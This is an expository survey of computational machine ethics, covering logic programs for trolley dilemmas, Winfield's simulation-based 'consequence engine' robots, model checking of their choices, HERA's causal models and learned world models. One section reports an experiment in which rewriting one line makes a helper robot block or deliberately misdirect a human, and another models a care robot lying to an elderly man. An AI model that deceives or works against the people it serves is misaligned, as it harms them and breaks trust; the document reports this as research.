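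Pereira and Saptawijaya put both possibilities into a third version of the loop program. A man may already be standing on the loop. If the loop is empty, the agent can throw the switch and then push a man onto it. The program labels the outcome `standing_hitting` if the trolley hits a man who was already there and `placing_hitting` if it hits a man the agent put there. Under the doctrine of triple effect, only `placing_hitting` counts as intentional killing.

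| Action | Loop | Deaths | After the constraints | After the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Man there | 5 | Kept | Discarded |
| Throw switch | Man there | 1 | Kept | Kept |
| Watch | Empty | 5 | Kept | Kept |
| Throw switch | Empty | 5 | Kept | Discarded |
| Throw switch and shove man | Empty | 1 | Discarded | – |

The program therefore turns the trolley towards a man who is already there, but does not put a man in its path. The preference for fewer deaths cannot explain everything in the last column. With the loop empty, five people die whether the agent watches or only throws the switch, yet the program keeps one scenario and discards the other. Pereira and Saptawijaya do not give the preference rule they used for this version.

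They explain the difference between the two killings using ACORDA's `inspect` device, which checks what follows from assumptions already made without adding new ones. If the man is already on the loop, the program needs to assume only that the agent throws the switch to confirm that he is in the way. If the loop is empty, it has to assume a further action, the shove. On the footbridge, however, a single shove is enough and triple effect still forbids it, so needing a further action is not what makes a killing intentional.

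Kamm's distinction also concerns the agent's reasons, which the program does not represent. It would give the same verdict if the agent threw the switch because he hated the man on the loop. *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2012), which two of the programs' creators co-wrote, argues against Kamm's reading. In its version of the case, the man on the loop might step off in time. The paper maintains that throwing the switch is still intentional killing, because the agent must be hoping that the man's body will slow the trolley and would otherwise leave the switch alone.

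### How much the agreement shows

Pereira and Saptawijaya knew the human verdicts before they wrote the programs, and they defined an appropriate moral decision as one that matches what most people decide. The programs' agreement with those verdicts therefore shows that ACORDA can express them. It would have been stronger evidence for their account of intention if they had fixed the rules before trying them on new cases.

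The programs are still more than a list of answers. One idea, that a killing is intentional if a human body stops the trolley, gives the right verdict in five cases. It also fits the bystander case, where nobody's body stops the trolley, although the modeller labelled that case directly. But the idea applies only to trolleys. A program about a surgeon who takes one patient's organs to save five others would need a new rule for intentional killing, and to write it the modeller would already have to know that the patient's death was a means.

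Even in a trolley case, whether a program labels a death intentional can depend on which facts the modeller includes. The man-in-front program has the rock on the side track and the man, Jack, in front of it. If we add that Jack is also on the side track, which is true in the story, and that he is heavy, the program derives that he slows the trolley, labels his death intentional and forbids throwing the switch. But the rock behind him would have saved the five even without his death, so the deletion test that Lindner and colleagues use would still count it as a side effect.

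The constraint also depends on exact spelling. In the published program for the single loop with a man or a rock, the ending for an intentional killing is `end(save(5), i_kill(N))`. The rule that defines intentional killing refers to `end(save_men, i_kill(Y))`, which doesn't match, so the published program would not rule out the killing. The reported result presumably came from a version in which the two terms matched.

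The human data are another weak point. Mikhail's participants judged the loop case impermissible, but most people in the much larger survey by Awad and colleagues chose to sacrifice the man. Pereira and Saptawijaya can match either result by choosing between double and triple effect, so the loop case does not test their approach. People may also be judging a different situation from the one in the trolley programs, which treat every outcome as certain. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (2017) reports that participants may not believe the outcomes in such stories are certain, and that their probability estimates were associated with their choices.

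Other researchers in logic programming wanted the program, rather than the programmer, to do more of the moral reasoning. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, complained that computational ethics too often builds the moral reasoning into the system in advance and feeds it "atomic answers". Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues (2018), in *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality*, objected that Pereira and Saptawijaya's work offers no general method for ethical dilemmas.

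Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules of each case. They say they meant to show that logic programming can express different moral views, not to defend those views or resolve the dilemmas. They later developed a counterfactual test for whether a harm is a means, which does not need the "intentional killing" label.

### The case for explicit rules

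Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted a toolkit in which a modeller could write down any moral rule and see what follows from it. They thought logic programming suited this because default negation can express exceptions to a rule, abduction can generate the possible decisions, and preferences can rank them. Other researchers at the time were training neural networks and other learning systems on examples of moral dilemmas. Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs do not learn, so a reader can trace each verdict to the rule that produced it, which makes mistakes such as the mismatched endings easy to find.

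The rules are also easy to change. In the third loop program, double effect would count both `standing_hitting` and `placing_hitting` as intentional killing, whereas triple effect counts only `placing_hitting`. A modeller can switch between the principles by adding or removing one rule and compare the results. Pereira and Saptawijaya hoped that such programs would help cognitive scientists study moral judgement and help teachers explain it to children. They also argued that autonomous agents would need to make moral decisions in fields such as health care.

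Their plans included rules for resolving conflicts between moral rules, and ready-made moral rules for decisions too urgent for full deliberation. They also wanted ACORDA to learn from its mistakes. After an action, it would receive a report of what had happened. If the report showed an unexpected side effect or a wrong prediction, ACORDA would add constraints or revise its utilities and probabilities.

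Lopes and Pereira published an interactive story in 2010 in which a robot's moral rules change, and Saptawijaya and Pereira later rebuilt it in a newer system. The robot must rescue a princess by fighting one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. Under its first rule, it fights only if its survival value against the guard is above 0.6. The values are 0.4 for the spider and 0.7 for the ninja, so it chooses the ninja. The princess then forbids it to kill a human, and it gives up because no acceptable opponent is left. When she adds a rule that it must save her at any cost, it fights the spider and dies. The robot applies each new rule correctly, but the princess decides which rules are in force, so the story does not show a machine resolving a moral conflict for itself.

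### Uncertain outcomes and unseen actions

Han and colleagues combined the evolution prospection system with P-log, a logic-programming language for calculating probabilities. In their version of the bystander case, the five people may help each other off the track. Each person has a 0.6 probability of getting help. Anyone who gets help dies with probability 0.4, and anyone who doesn't is certain to die. Each person therefore dies with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and all five die with probability 0.64⁵, or about 0.107.

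The program multiplies this probability by five and gets 0.54, which is less than the one death that throwing the switch would cause, so it recommends watching. But the calculation leaves out every outcome in which one to four people die. On the same figures, the expected number of deaths from watching is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, so an agent trying to minimise expected deaths should throw the switch.

They also changed the footbridge case so that the man Ian shoves may land near a switch, survive, and use it to save the five. The man may also take revenge on Ian, which has a utility of −10, compared with −5 for five deaths. This program has no constraint against intentional killing and chooses the option with the higher expected utility. In one test, the five are certain to die if Ian watches, while the shove is certain to save them without killing anyone. The program still recommends watching when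 the probability of revenge is 0.6, because 0.6 × (−10) = −6 is worse than −5. Han and colleagues interpret this as the decision maker putting their own safety first.

*Modeling morality using logic programming* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2016) includes reasoning about uncertain actions alongside the ACORDA trolley programs. The main example, which first appeared in the 2012 paper, is a jury trial. A man has died on the side track, and a witness saw Ian on the bridge, but nobody saw a shove. The jury must decide whether Ian pushed the man intentionally, in violation of double effect.

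The program considers whether Ian was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery, since either could suggest an accident. Each has a prior probability of 0.4. The program returns a guilty verdict if the probability of an intentional shove is above 0.95, and a not guilty verdict if it is below 0.6. In between, it gives no verdict, and the jury needs more evidence. The figures in the model lead to these results:

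| Evidence | Probability of an intentional shove | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ian was running and the bridge was slippery | 0.05 | Not guilty |
| The bridge was slippery; nothing known about running | 0.29 | Not guilty |
| Ian was running and the bridge was not slippery | 0.55 | Not guilty |
| Nothing known about either | 0.597 | Not guilty |
| The bridge was not slippery; nothing known about running | 0.80 | None |
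| Ian was not running and the bridge was not slippery | 0.97 | Guilty |

Han and colleagues report 0.79 for a bridge that was not slippery, slightly less than their published figures imply. When given no evidence, the program returns a verdict of not guilty instead of no verdict only because 0.597 is just below the threshold of 0.6. They give no reason for choosing that threshold. They do not claim to capture the full complexity of a court.

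Unlike the trolley programs, this one evaluates an agent after the act and infers the agent's intention from evidence. The modeller still supplies the probability of an intentional shove for each combination of running and slipperiness. The program combines those probabilities correctly but has no model of what Ian was trying to achieve.

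## Robots that simulate each action before choosing, 2014 to 2018

A logic program can predict a consequence only if a modeller has written a rule for it. In the trolley programs, the modeller had to state that a heavy body on the track stops the trolley. A robot can instead use an onboard simulator of itself and its surroundings to test each possible action and predict where everyone would end up. Winfield, Blum and Liu described such a system, which they called a consequence engine, in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) and tested it on small mobile robots.

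### How the consequence engine works

The robot has an ordinary controller that can drive it to a destination without help. The consequence engine runs alongside the controller and repeats four steps:

1. It sets up the simulator to match the current positions and headings of the robot and anyone nearby.
2. It simulates each action the robot could take next, together with what the others would do meanwhile.
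3. It gives each predicted outcome a danger score for the robot and for each of the others.
4. It applies a safety and ethics rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller, which acts on it.

Robohub's *On internal models consequence engines and popperian creatures* describes the consequence engine as a governor, which blocks bad actions and leaves the controller to choose from the rest. A rescue is therefore possible only if the controller generates an action that would achieve it.

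Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a human both heading for a hole. A safe outcome scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the human reaches the hole |
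| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the action least dangerous for the human. Here the robot turns right and accepts a collision, although two other actions would have kept it perfectly safe. Winfield and colleagues compare this with Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or, by doing nothing, to let them come to harm. They don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

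### One robot in danger, then two

In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the human. It drove straight ahead and swerved to avoid obstacles, but it could not detect the hole. The hole was a virtual square 60 cm across in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The ethical robot could save the second robot by getting in its way and making it swerve.

The engine ran every half second. Its simulator ran at about 600 times real time, so in each cycle it could simulate 300 seconds of events, enough to test about 30 actions 10 seconds ahead. The actions were moves to points on a grid around the hole and the robot's destination. A formula replaced the hand-written scores. It favoured points near the destination and, when the simulator predicted danger to another robot, points near that robot. With this second term, the programmers wrote part of the rescue into the scoring. Winfield and colleagues say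 the term was not strictly necessary but made the robot react much faster.

The ethical robot avoided the hole in every run on its own, and it saved the other robot in every run with one in danger. Winfield and colleagues give no number of runs for these two trials. They then added a second robot in danger, at the same distance from the hole as the first, and ran the experiment 33 times. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, gives the counts:

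| Robots saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 failures, the ethical robot had time to save one of the two robots in danger. It set off towards one, turned towards the other almost immediately, and reached neither in time. Its engine started over every half second and kept no record of the rescue it had begun, so small changes in the scores could reverse its choice. The successes depended on chance differences in starting position and timing, which put one robot in detectable danger before the other.

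Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing which of the two to save because they thought ethicists should write it. Even without one, the robot would probably have rescued at least one of them in most of the failed runs if it had picked one at random and kept going.

### Adding orders and a model of the human

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the method to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. A separate "Ethical Layer" simulates and scores each proposed action before the robot acts. The arena contained two tables, one designated dangerous. The simulator assumes that the human walks straight towards the table they are facing, stops if the robot comes within half a metre, and wants the robot to obey orders.

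This robot considers at most five destinations: the two tables and three points on the human's predicted path. It drops any point that it could not reach before the human. The simulator then predicts how far from the dangerous table each of them would finish. For a distance of *d* metres, the safety score is

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

This gives 0.08 at the table, 0.5 a quarter of a metre away and 0.92 half a metre away. If the human's score is above 0.75, the robot rates the action by its own safety and whether it is obeying an order. Otherwise, it rates the action by the human's score alone.

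Four experiments tested whether the robot ranked human safety above obedience and obedience above its own safety, as Asimov's laws require. With no orders and nobody in danger, it avoided the dangerous table, but it went there when ordered to. When the human stand-in headed for the danger, the robot intercepted it. In the last experiment, the robot delayed carrying out an order so that it could intercept the stand-in first.

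To prevent needless switching, the robot overrides its current course only if the best option scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This rule would not settle a choice between two people in equal danger, because neither rescue would score that much higher than the other. Vanderelst and Winfield tested the robot with only one person.

### One line of code

A year later, the same researchers showed how easily such a robot can become harmful. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), a NAO robot helps a human stand-in choose between two buttons on the floor. Only the robot knows which button earns a reward. It can do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one, and its simulator assumes the human will follow its advice.

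The simulator produces one score for the human's outcome, *q*ₕ, and one for the robot's, *q*ₑ. A single line of code combines them into the value *q* that the robot maximises. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of that line.

| Version | Human heading for the correct button | Human heading for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical: *q* = *q*ₕ | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct button and the human switches |
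| Competitive: *q* = *q*ₑ | Robot takes the correct button and blocks the human | Robot takes the correct button and lets the human go wrong |
| Aggressive: *q* = −*q*ₕ | Robot points to the wrong button and the human switches | Robot does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield did not find this surprising, because helping people and harming them require the same predictions. They worried that a dishonest manufacturer, a careless user or a hacker could make such a change, and they doubted that encryption would stop a determined attacker. They concluded that it may be unwise to put ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

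The experiment shows what someone with access to the code can do, but not that an ethical robot is easier to break into than any other. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this robot is easier to turn into a weapon than one without explicit ethics, because a few rules control everything it does. The trolley programs share this weakness, since deleting one constraint would permit intentional killing. But keeping the ethics in a few rules also makes them easier to inspect, and even to prove things about.

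### Proving what the robot will choose

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. The physical arena has infinitely many states, so they rebuilt the experiment on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

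They also rewrote the engine to filter actions in order of priority. It first keeps the actions that are best for the humans, then narrows those to the ones that are best for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. It did prove that a human never fell in if the robot detected the danger and had a safe path to them. This proof does not cover the dilemma that the physical robot failed to handle, because whenever both humans in the model were in danger at once, the hole blocked the robot's path to one of them, so it never had to choose between them.

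In a further calculation, the first human never fell in, and the second fell in with a probability of about 72%. This happened because the robot began by moving to a far corner to get closer to its goal, before anyone was in detectable danger, and could not reach the second human from there.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine chooses an action that drops a human into the hole only if every other action would do so too. It lets the robot fall in only if every other action would make a human fall or collide with something, or would also make the robot fall. Because the engine puts humans first, it would let the robot fall into the hole to spare a human a minor collision. Dennis and colleagues list as a limitation that it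 can't weigh a small harm to a human against a large harm to the robot.

These proofs applied to a reconstruction of the engine. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed the gap between the code that was verified and the code that the robot ran. They automatically translated a working NAO robot's decision code into a form that the model checker could examine. The code compares options by human safety first, then obedience, then robot safety, instead of using a single desirability score, and it logs the reason for each choice. If every option from the ordinary controller endangers the human, a planner proposes new ones.

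With two options to compare, the checker confirmed each of Asimov's laws in under a minute, after exploring 1,192 states. With three, it had not finished after a week, so Bremner and colleagues stopped it. They then added the assumption that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. Each check then finished in 64 to 77 hours, after exploring 1.7 million states. The robot compared five options in the rescue experiments, but Bremner and colleagues consider checking three sufficient because the planner adds three at a time.

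All of these proofs take the simulator's predictions as given, so they establish only that the robot chooses correctly if it has predicted correctly. Verification work has continued since, and the code released with *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) includes a verified example of a human approaching a hazard.

### Gains and gaps

With simulation, the modeller does not have to list the consequences of each action. A NAO robot used positions, walking speeds and the distance at which people stop to work out that standing at a certain point would save the human, without anyone having written a rule for it. If the dangerous table moves, the same code finds a new place to stand. The designers still had to choose to test points on the human's path and to judge the results by distance from the table.

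The engine does not record how an outcome comes about, so it cannot distinguish a means from a side effect. In the example with the hole, the collision is a harm with a score of 4, but it also keeps the human from falling in, so it is a means by the deletion test that Lindner and colleagues apply to plans. Most people would accept the collision because the person bumped is the person saved, but the engine would make the same choice if they were two different people. Dennis and colleagues' version adds up the danger to all humans. If each death scores 10, waiting on the footbridge scores 50 and pushing the man scores 10, so the robot would push him. Winfield acknowledged in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that simulation suits an ethics of consequences and that a robot with an ethics of duty would be much harder to build. A simulator could in principle support the deletion test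 by rerunning an action with one effect removed, but these robots do not.

They also simulate only a short way ahead. The first robot simulated one action for 10 seconds, and Dennis and colleagues point out that such an engine cannot detect when an action will leave it with only unethical choices. The move to the far corner of the grid was such a mistake.

The robot's choices can be only as good as its simulator. The 2014 robot assumed that the others would keep moving in a straight line, and its model of the arena was fixed in advance. Bremner and colleagues' robot misjudged walking times and met the human from the side instead of on the path. Frequent re-simulation corrected both kinds of error, since predictions improve as the robots get closer. This works for slow robots in a small arena, but it can't undo an action that causes harm immediately.

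### Learned simulators in 2025 and 2026

Robotics researchers now often replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will follow an action. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes systems that propose several sequences of movements, predict the result of each and carry out the one with the best predicted result. They follow essentially the same cycle as the consequence engine, and usually judge results by success at a task.

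In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) use such predictions to prevent accidents. Their system plans a short movement for a robot arm, generates images of the likely result, and passes them to a small network that estimates the risk. If the risk is too high, the arm backs away and the system plans again. The network learned from about 25,000 examples labelled according to what happened when a robot carried out the movement. The outcomes included collisions, dropped objects and a knife touching a person's hand.

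In 400 simulated trials, the check cut the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. A version without the predicted images cut it to 16.8%, so looking ahead accounts for part of the improvement. On a real robot arm, hazards in deliberately risky set-ups fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs. The benefit was smaller on tasks outside the training data, where the rate fell from 29.8% to 17.3%.

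The arm predicts only about one second ahead, compared with 10 seconds for the 2014 robot, though its simulator can represent slips and falls, which the older one could not. It also does less with its predictions. It can reject a dangerous movement but cannot take a risk to rescue someone, and it scores physical danger without applying a moral principle.

Learned simulators make accuracy a more serious problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that errors build up over a long prediction and that a planner tends to pick actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If the model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, it may predict a clear path, and the planner may choose that path for that reason. A robot that selects the least harmful predicted future is exposed to the same error, since an action can look harmless just because the model failed to predict the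 harm.

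## Deriving from a causal model whether a harm is a means, 2015 to 2022

In the trolley programs of 2007, the modeller decided which killings were intentional and wrote that decision into a rule. Berreby and colleagues pointed out that none of the conditions in such a rule concern intention. Another program could attach the opposite label to the same conditions. In *Towards Modeling Morality Computationally with Logic Programming*, Saptawijaya and Pereira planned to uncover intentions with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different.

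### Removing the harm from a logic program

Pereira and Saptawijaya carried out this plan in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*. As in the deletion test for plans, a harm counts as a means if the goal would not have been achieved had the harm not happened, and as a side effect otherwise.

They adapted a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, leaving out his probabilities:

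1. Find the assumptions that explain what happened, and fix them as facts.
2. Override the event in question, so that it does not happen.
3. Run the program again and check whether the result still follows.

The first step matters because the answer depends on what else was happening. In one example, a forest burns during a storm. If lightning was the only source of flames, there would have been no fire without it, but if the explanation also includes a barbecue, the forest would have burned anyway.

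Two bombing cases show how the procedure separates means from side effects. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, which ends the war, and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. With the abbreviations spelled out, the rules are:

| Terror bombing | Tactical bombing |
|---|---|
| `civilian_target_hit ← terror_bombing` | `military_target_hit ← tactical_bombing` |
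| `civilians_die ← civilian_target_hit` | `civilians_die ← tactical_bombing` |
| `enemy_terrified ← civilians_die` | `war_ends ← military_target_hit` |
| `war_ends ← enemy_terrified` | |

To remove the deaths, the program adds the condition `not make_not(civilians_die)` to the rule that produces them, and then adds `make_not(civilians_die)` as a fact, so the rule no longer applies. In the first program, the enemy is then no longer terrified and the war goes on, so the deaths were a means. In the second, the war still ends, so they were a side effect. An agent that has not yet acted can run the same test by treating its predicted outcome as if it had happened.

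Neither program contains a label for intention, but the verdict still depends on the modeller's account of how the war ends. If the modeller wrote that the destruction of homes, rather than the deaths, terrifies the enemy, the deaths in the terror bombing would become a side effect too.

Pereira and Saptawijaya also returned to the loop case. If the trolley had not hit the man on the loop, the five would have died, so double effect forbids turning the trolley. To apply triple effect, the program evaluates a second statement, "if the man had not been pushed, the trolley would not have hit him". In the ordinary loop case nobody pushed the man, so the program finds no explanation for a push, the statement fails and the turn is permissible. If the agent has to push a man onto an empty loop, the statement is true and triple effect forbids the plan.

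This approach replaces the labels in their earlier loop program but, like that program, leaves out the agent's reasons for turning the trolley. Pereira and Saptawijaya's earlier papers had cited research in which people judged the turn impermissible, but here they cited a psychology study in which 56% of respondents permitted it.

### HERA and its causal agency models

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that applies several moral principles to the same description of a situation. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, call this description a causal agency model. It has the following parts, shown here for the bystander case:

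| Part | Bystander model |
|---|---|
| Actions | Throw the switch (*a*₁); refrain (*a*₂) |
| Consequences | The one dies (*c*₁); the five die (*c*₂) |
| Mechanisms | *c*₁ := *a*₁; *c*₂ := not *a*₁ |
| Utilities | −1 if the one dies, 1 if he lives; −5 if the five die, 5 if they live |
| Intentions | To throw the switch, and that the five live |

Each mechanism is an equation that makes a consequence true or false depending on actions and other consequences. No consequence can depend on itself, even indirectly, so once the agent picks an action, the program can work out every consequence in order.

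HERA defines a cause by a but-for test. One fact causes another if both are true and the second would be false if we set the first to false and recalculated the rest. The modeller lists the agent's goals as intentions, and HERA uses this test to find the means.

A moral principle is a logical formula, and an action is permissible if the formula is true in the model. The condition on means, for example, requires that no consequence with negative utility cause one with positive utility. The program also records which conditions failed, and a robot called IMMANUEL turns that record into a spoken explanation.

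Lindner and colleagues applied the utilitarian principle, the Pareto principle and the principle of double effect to three dilemmas. The utilitarian principle permits only the option with the highest total utility. The Pareto principle permits any option unless an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none.

| Dilemma | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch to save five | Must act | Either option | May act |
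| Throw the biggest person off a sinking boat to save three others | Must act | Must act | May act |
| Lie to an elderly man so that he exercises | Must act | Either option | May not act |

In the lying case, a care robot tells Mr Smith that it will be scrapped unless he does his exercises. This false belief motivates him to exercise, and exercise makes him healthy. His health is worth 5 and the false belief −1, so the total is positive. But if we remove the false belief, he no longer exercises, so the false belief is a harm used as a means to his health, and double effect forbids the lie.

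The table leaves out refraining under double effect because Lindner and colleagues treat it inconsistently. In their table of results they call the principle inapplicable, since refraining causes nothing in their models, but in the text they call refraining permissible. Their formula would forbid refraining, because it requires the agent to intend some good consequence.

They gave three reasons for including several principles. An action that satisfies all of them may be acceptable to more people. If the principles disagree, a robot can hesitate and ask a human. Designers can also give different robots different moral outlooks. These reasons don't determine which principle should prevail when a robot has to act without asking.

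The library can also represent uncertainty about values. In one example, a robot can kill three people or bake them a cake, and does not know whether deaths and cakes are good or bad. It starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, and updates the probabilities, assuming each reaction is right 80% of the time. Its confidence that killing is permissible falls to 0.20 under the utilitarian principle and double effect, but only to 0.36 under the Pareto principle. The Pareto principle also permits killing in the model where deaths and cakes are both bad, because neither option is better in every respect.

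### The smart home that would not evacuate

A principle that gives sensible verdicts on dilemmas can fail in a situation where nobody sees a dilemma. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, gives an example from work with Lindner, Bentzen and Michael Fisher in 2021. A smart home can switch on the lights and tell people to leave. Safety is worth 10, while having the lights on and having people leave the house are worth −1 each. The mechanisms are:

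- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the home tries to evacuate them and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.
- A fire puts the house in danger.

Suppose a fire starts at night. If the home turns on the lights and evacuates everyone, the total value is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, before adding any value for being able to see. But people are no longer safe if we remove either the fact that they leave or the fact that the lights are on, because they cannot leave without being able to see. Both small harms, the lights and the evacuation, are therefore means to safety, so double effect forbids the evacuation.

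Assigning safety a value of 10,000 would not help, because the condition on means does not depend on how much good the harm achieves. Daylight would not help either, because leaving would still be a harm that serves as a means, even though the home would not need the lights.

Dennis and her collaborators let the values and rules change with the context. A context specification is a pair ⟨φ, *f*⟩, where φ describes a situation and *f* updates the current values and rules when φ is true. For instance, if φ is "there is danger in the house", *f* could set the negative value of leaving to zero or replace double effect with the utilitarian principle, so that the home would evacuate its occupants.

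This approach works only in contexts that someone has foreseen. A specification that mentions fire would not help with a gas leak. The approach also returns part of the moral judgement to the modeller, who has to decide when to override double effect.

Dennis recommends several kinds of check before anyone relies on such a system. These include proving that it always chooses the least bad option according to its own principle, and sanity checks, such as whether safety overrides other concerns. The smart home could pass the proof, since it applies double effect correctly, but a sanity check that people get out in a fire would expose the problem.

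The result in this example also depends heavily on what counts as a harm. Most people would not call switching on a light a harm that needs moral justification, and setting a minimum size for harms would remove that objection. Another solution would be to recognise that the people who have to leave are the same people whom leaving saves. HERA cannot represent this because its models do not contain the people affected, which Lindner and colleagues list as a limitation. A principle therefore cannot take into account whether the people who are harmed also benefit.

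### Extracting the reasons for a verdict

Because HERA's principles are formulas, a program can work out which facts a verdict depends on. Lindner and Möllney distinguish two kinds of reason in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict. A necessary reason is a smallest condition without which the verdict would have been different.

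In their example, a trolley is heading for person 1, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it towards person 2. They apply a do-no-harm principle, which forbids any action that causes a bad consequence. Pulling the lever is therefore forbidden, and the sufficient reason is that person 2's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each part of that reason is also necessary, because pulling the lever would be permissible if the death were not bad or if pulling the lever did not cause it.

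The shortest explanations come from necessary reasons that are also part of a sufficient reason. Lindner and Möllney adapted this idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work on causes. Here HERA can generate the explanation that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the death of person 2.

If pulling the lever kills both people, the robot has no short explanation to give. Either death is enough to forbid the action, so each is a sufficient reason. Neither is a necessary reason, because the other death would still forbid the action. The necessary reasons all take an "either–or" form, such as "pulling the lever causes the death of person 1 or of person 2". None of these is part of a sufficient reason, so the robot has to give one of the longer explanations.

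The method is also slow. To find sufficient reasons, the program lists every way of making the formula true and removes what isn't needed. The number of combinations can grow exponentially. An explanation under do-no-harm is quick, but one under double effect took several minutes on a desktop computer, even for this small trolley case.

A correct reason may also be a poor explanation. A listener who does not know the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death matters. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker about visiting a friend in hospital. "I am visiting you because visiting is not bad" may follow validly from a principle, but the friend would expect the visitor to mention caring about them.

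### When two causes are each enough

The but-for test itself fails in a similar way. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe two allied countries that carry out a terror bombing together. In their program, either country's killings are enough to terrify the enemy. If we remove only one country's killings, the other's still end the war, so neither set is a means when tested alone. To get the intended verdict, Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the bombing as a joint action and remove both sets together, which requires the modeller to know in advance which harms to group.

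HERA's boat case has the same structure. The biggest person will drown whether the crew throw them overboard or the boat sinks. According to the but-for test, throwing them overboard does not cause their death, because they would have died anyway. This is part of why double effect permits the act in HERA. Yet most people would say that the crew caused the death, even if they thought the act was justified.

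Berreby and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard philosophical example. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy was ready with another rock and would have shattered it if she had not. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but she still broke it. They solve the problem by following the chain of events that actually occurred.

### Following the chain of events

For this they used the event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. An event can start or end facts, and once a fact has started, it normally continues until another event ends it. Each event has preconditions, which are facts that must hold for it to happen. Berreby and colleagues distinguish actions, which the agent chooses, from automatic events, which happen once their preconditions hold. They wrote the rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming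 in which each solution is a stable model.

Their trolley program combines the bystander and footbridge cases in one world. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker is on a bridge. The trolley moves one section at a time. If it reaches a section with people on it, a crash kills them and stops the trolley.

None of these rules involves morality. Two more sets of rules derive causal relations from them. The first links an event to the facts it starts or ends, links a fact to the events that require it, and joins these links into chains. The second covers prevention, which the trolley cases need because the good result is that something does not happen. One event prevents another if it ends a fact the other depends on, the other's remaining requirements are met, and the other never occurs.

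A separate layer applies the doctrine of double effect. An event is undesirable if it ends a right, here the right to stay alive. An action is impermissible if it causes an undesirable event that in turn prevents another undesirable event or causes a desirable one. Two similar rules cover actions that prevent something desirable.

If the agent pushes the onlooker onto section 2, the trolley hits the onlooker and stops before reaching the five. The crash with the onlooker is a consequence of the push and prevents the crash with the five, so the push is impermissible. If the agent throws the switch, that action prevents the crash with the five. The crash on the side track comes later and prevents nothing, so throwing the switch is permissible. The program derives both results without a label and, unlike the plan model by Lindner and colleagues, without assuming that pushing is bad in itself.

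This program also avoids the problem of closeness, because it tests whole events. The crash both stops the trolley and kills the onlooker, so the program cannot treat the death as separate from the obstruction. But testing whole events can also produce the wrong answer. In the collapse bridge case, the falling bridge stops the trolley and kills the man standing on it. If the modeller represents the collapse as one event, the program would forbid it as an undesirable event that prevents the five deaths, even though it is permissible under double effect and most people judge it permissible.

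Two other features limit the result. The program must choose either the push or the switch and cannot do nothing. It also compares good and bad events in pairs, by the number of people each involves. If an action prevented one crash that would kill five people but caused two that each killed three, every comparison would favour acting, although six people would die instead of five.

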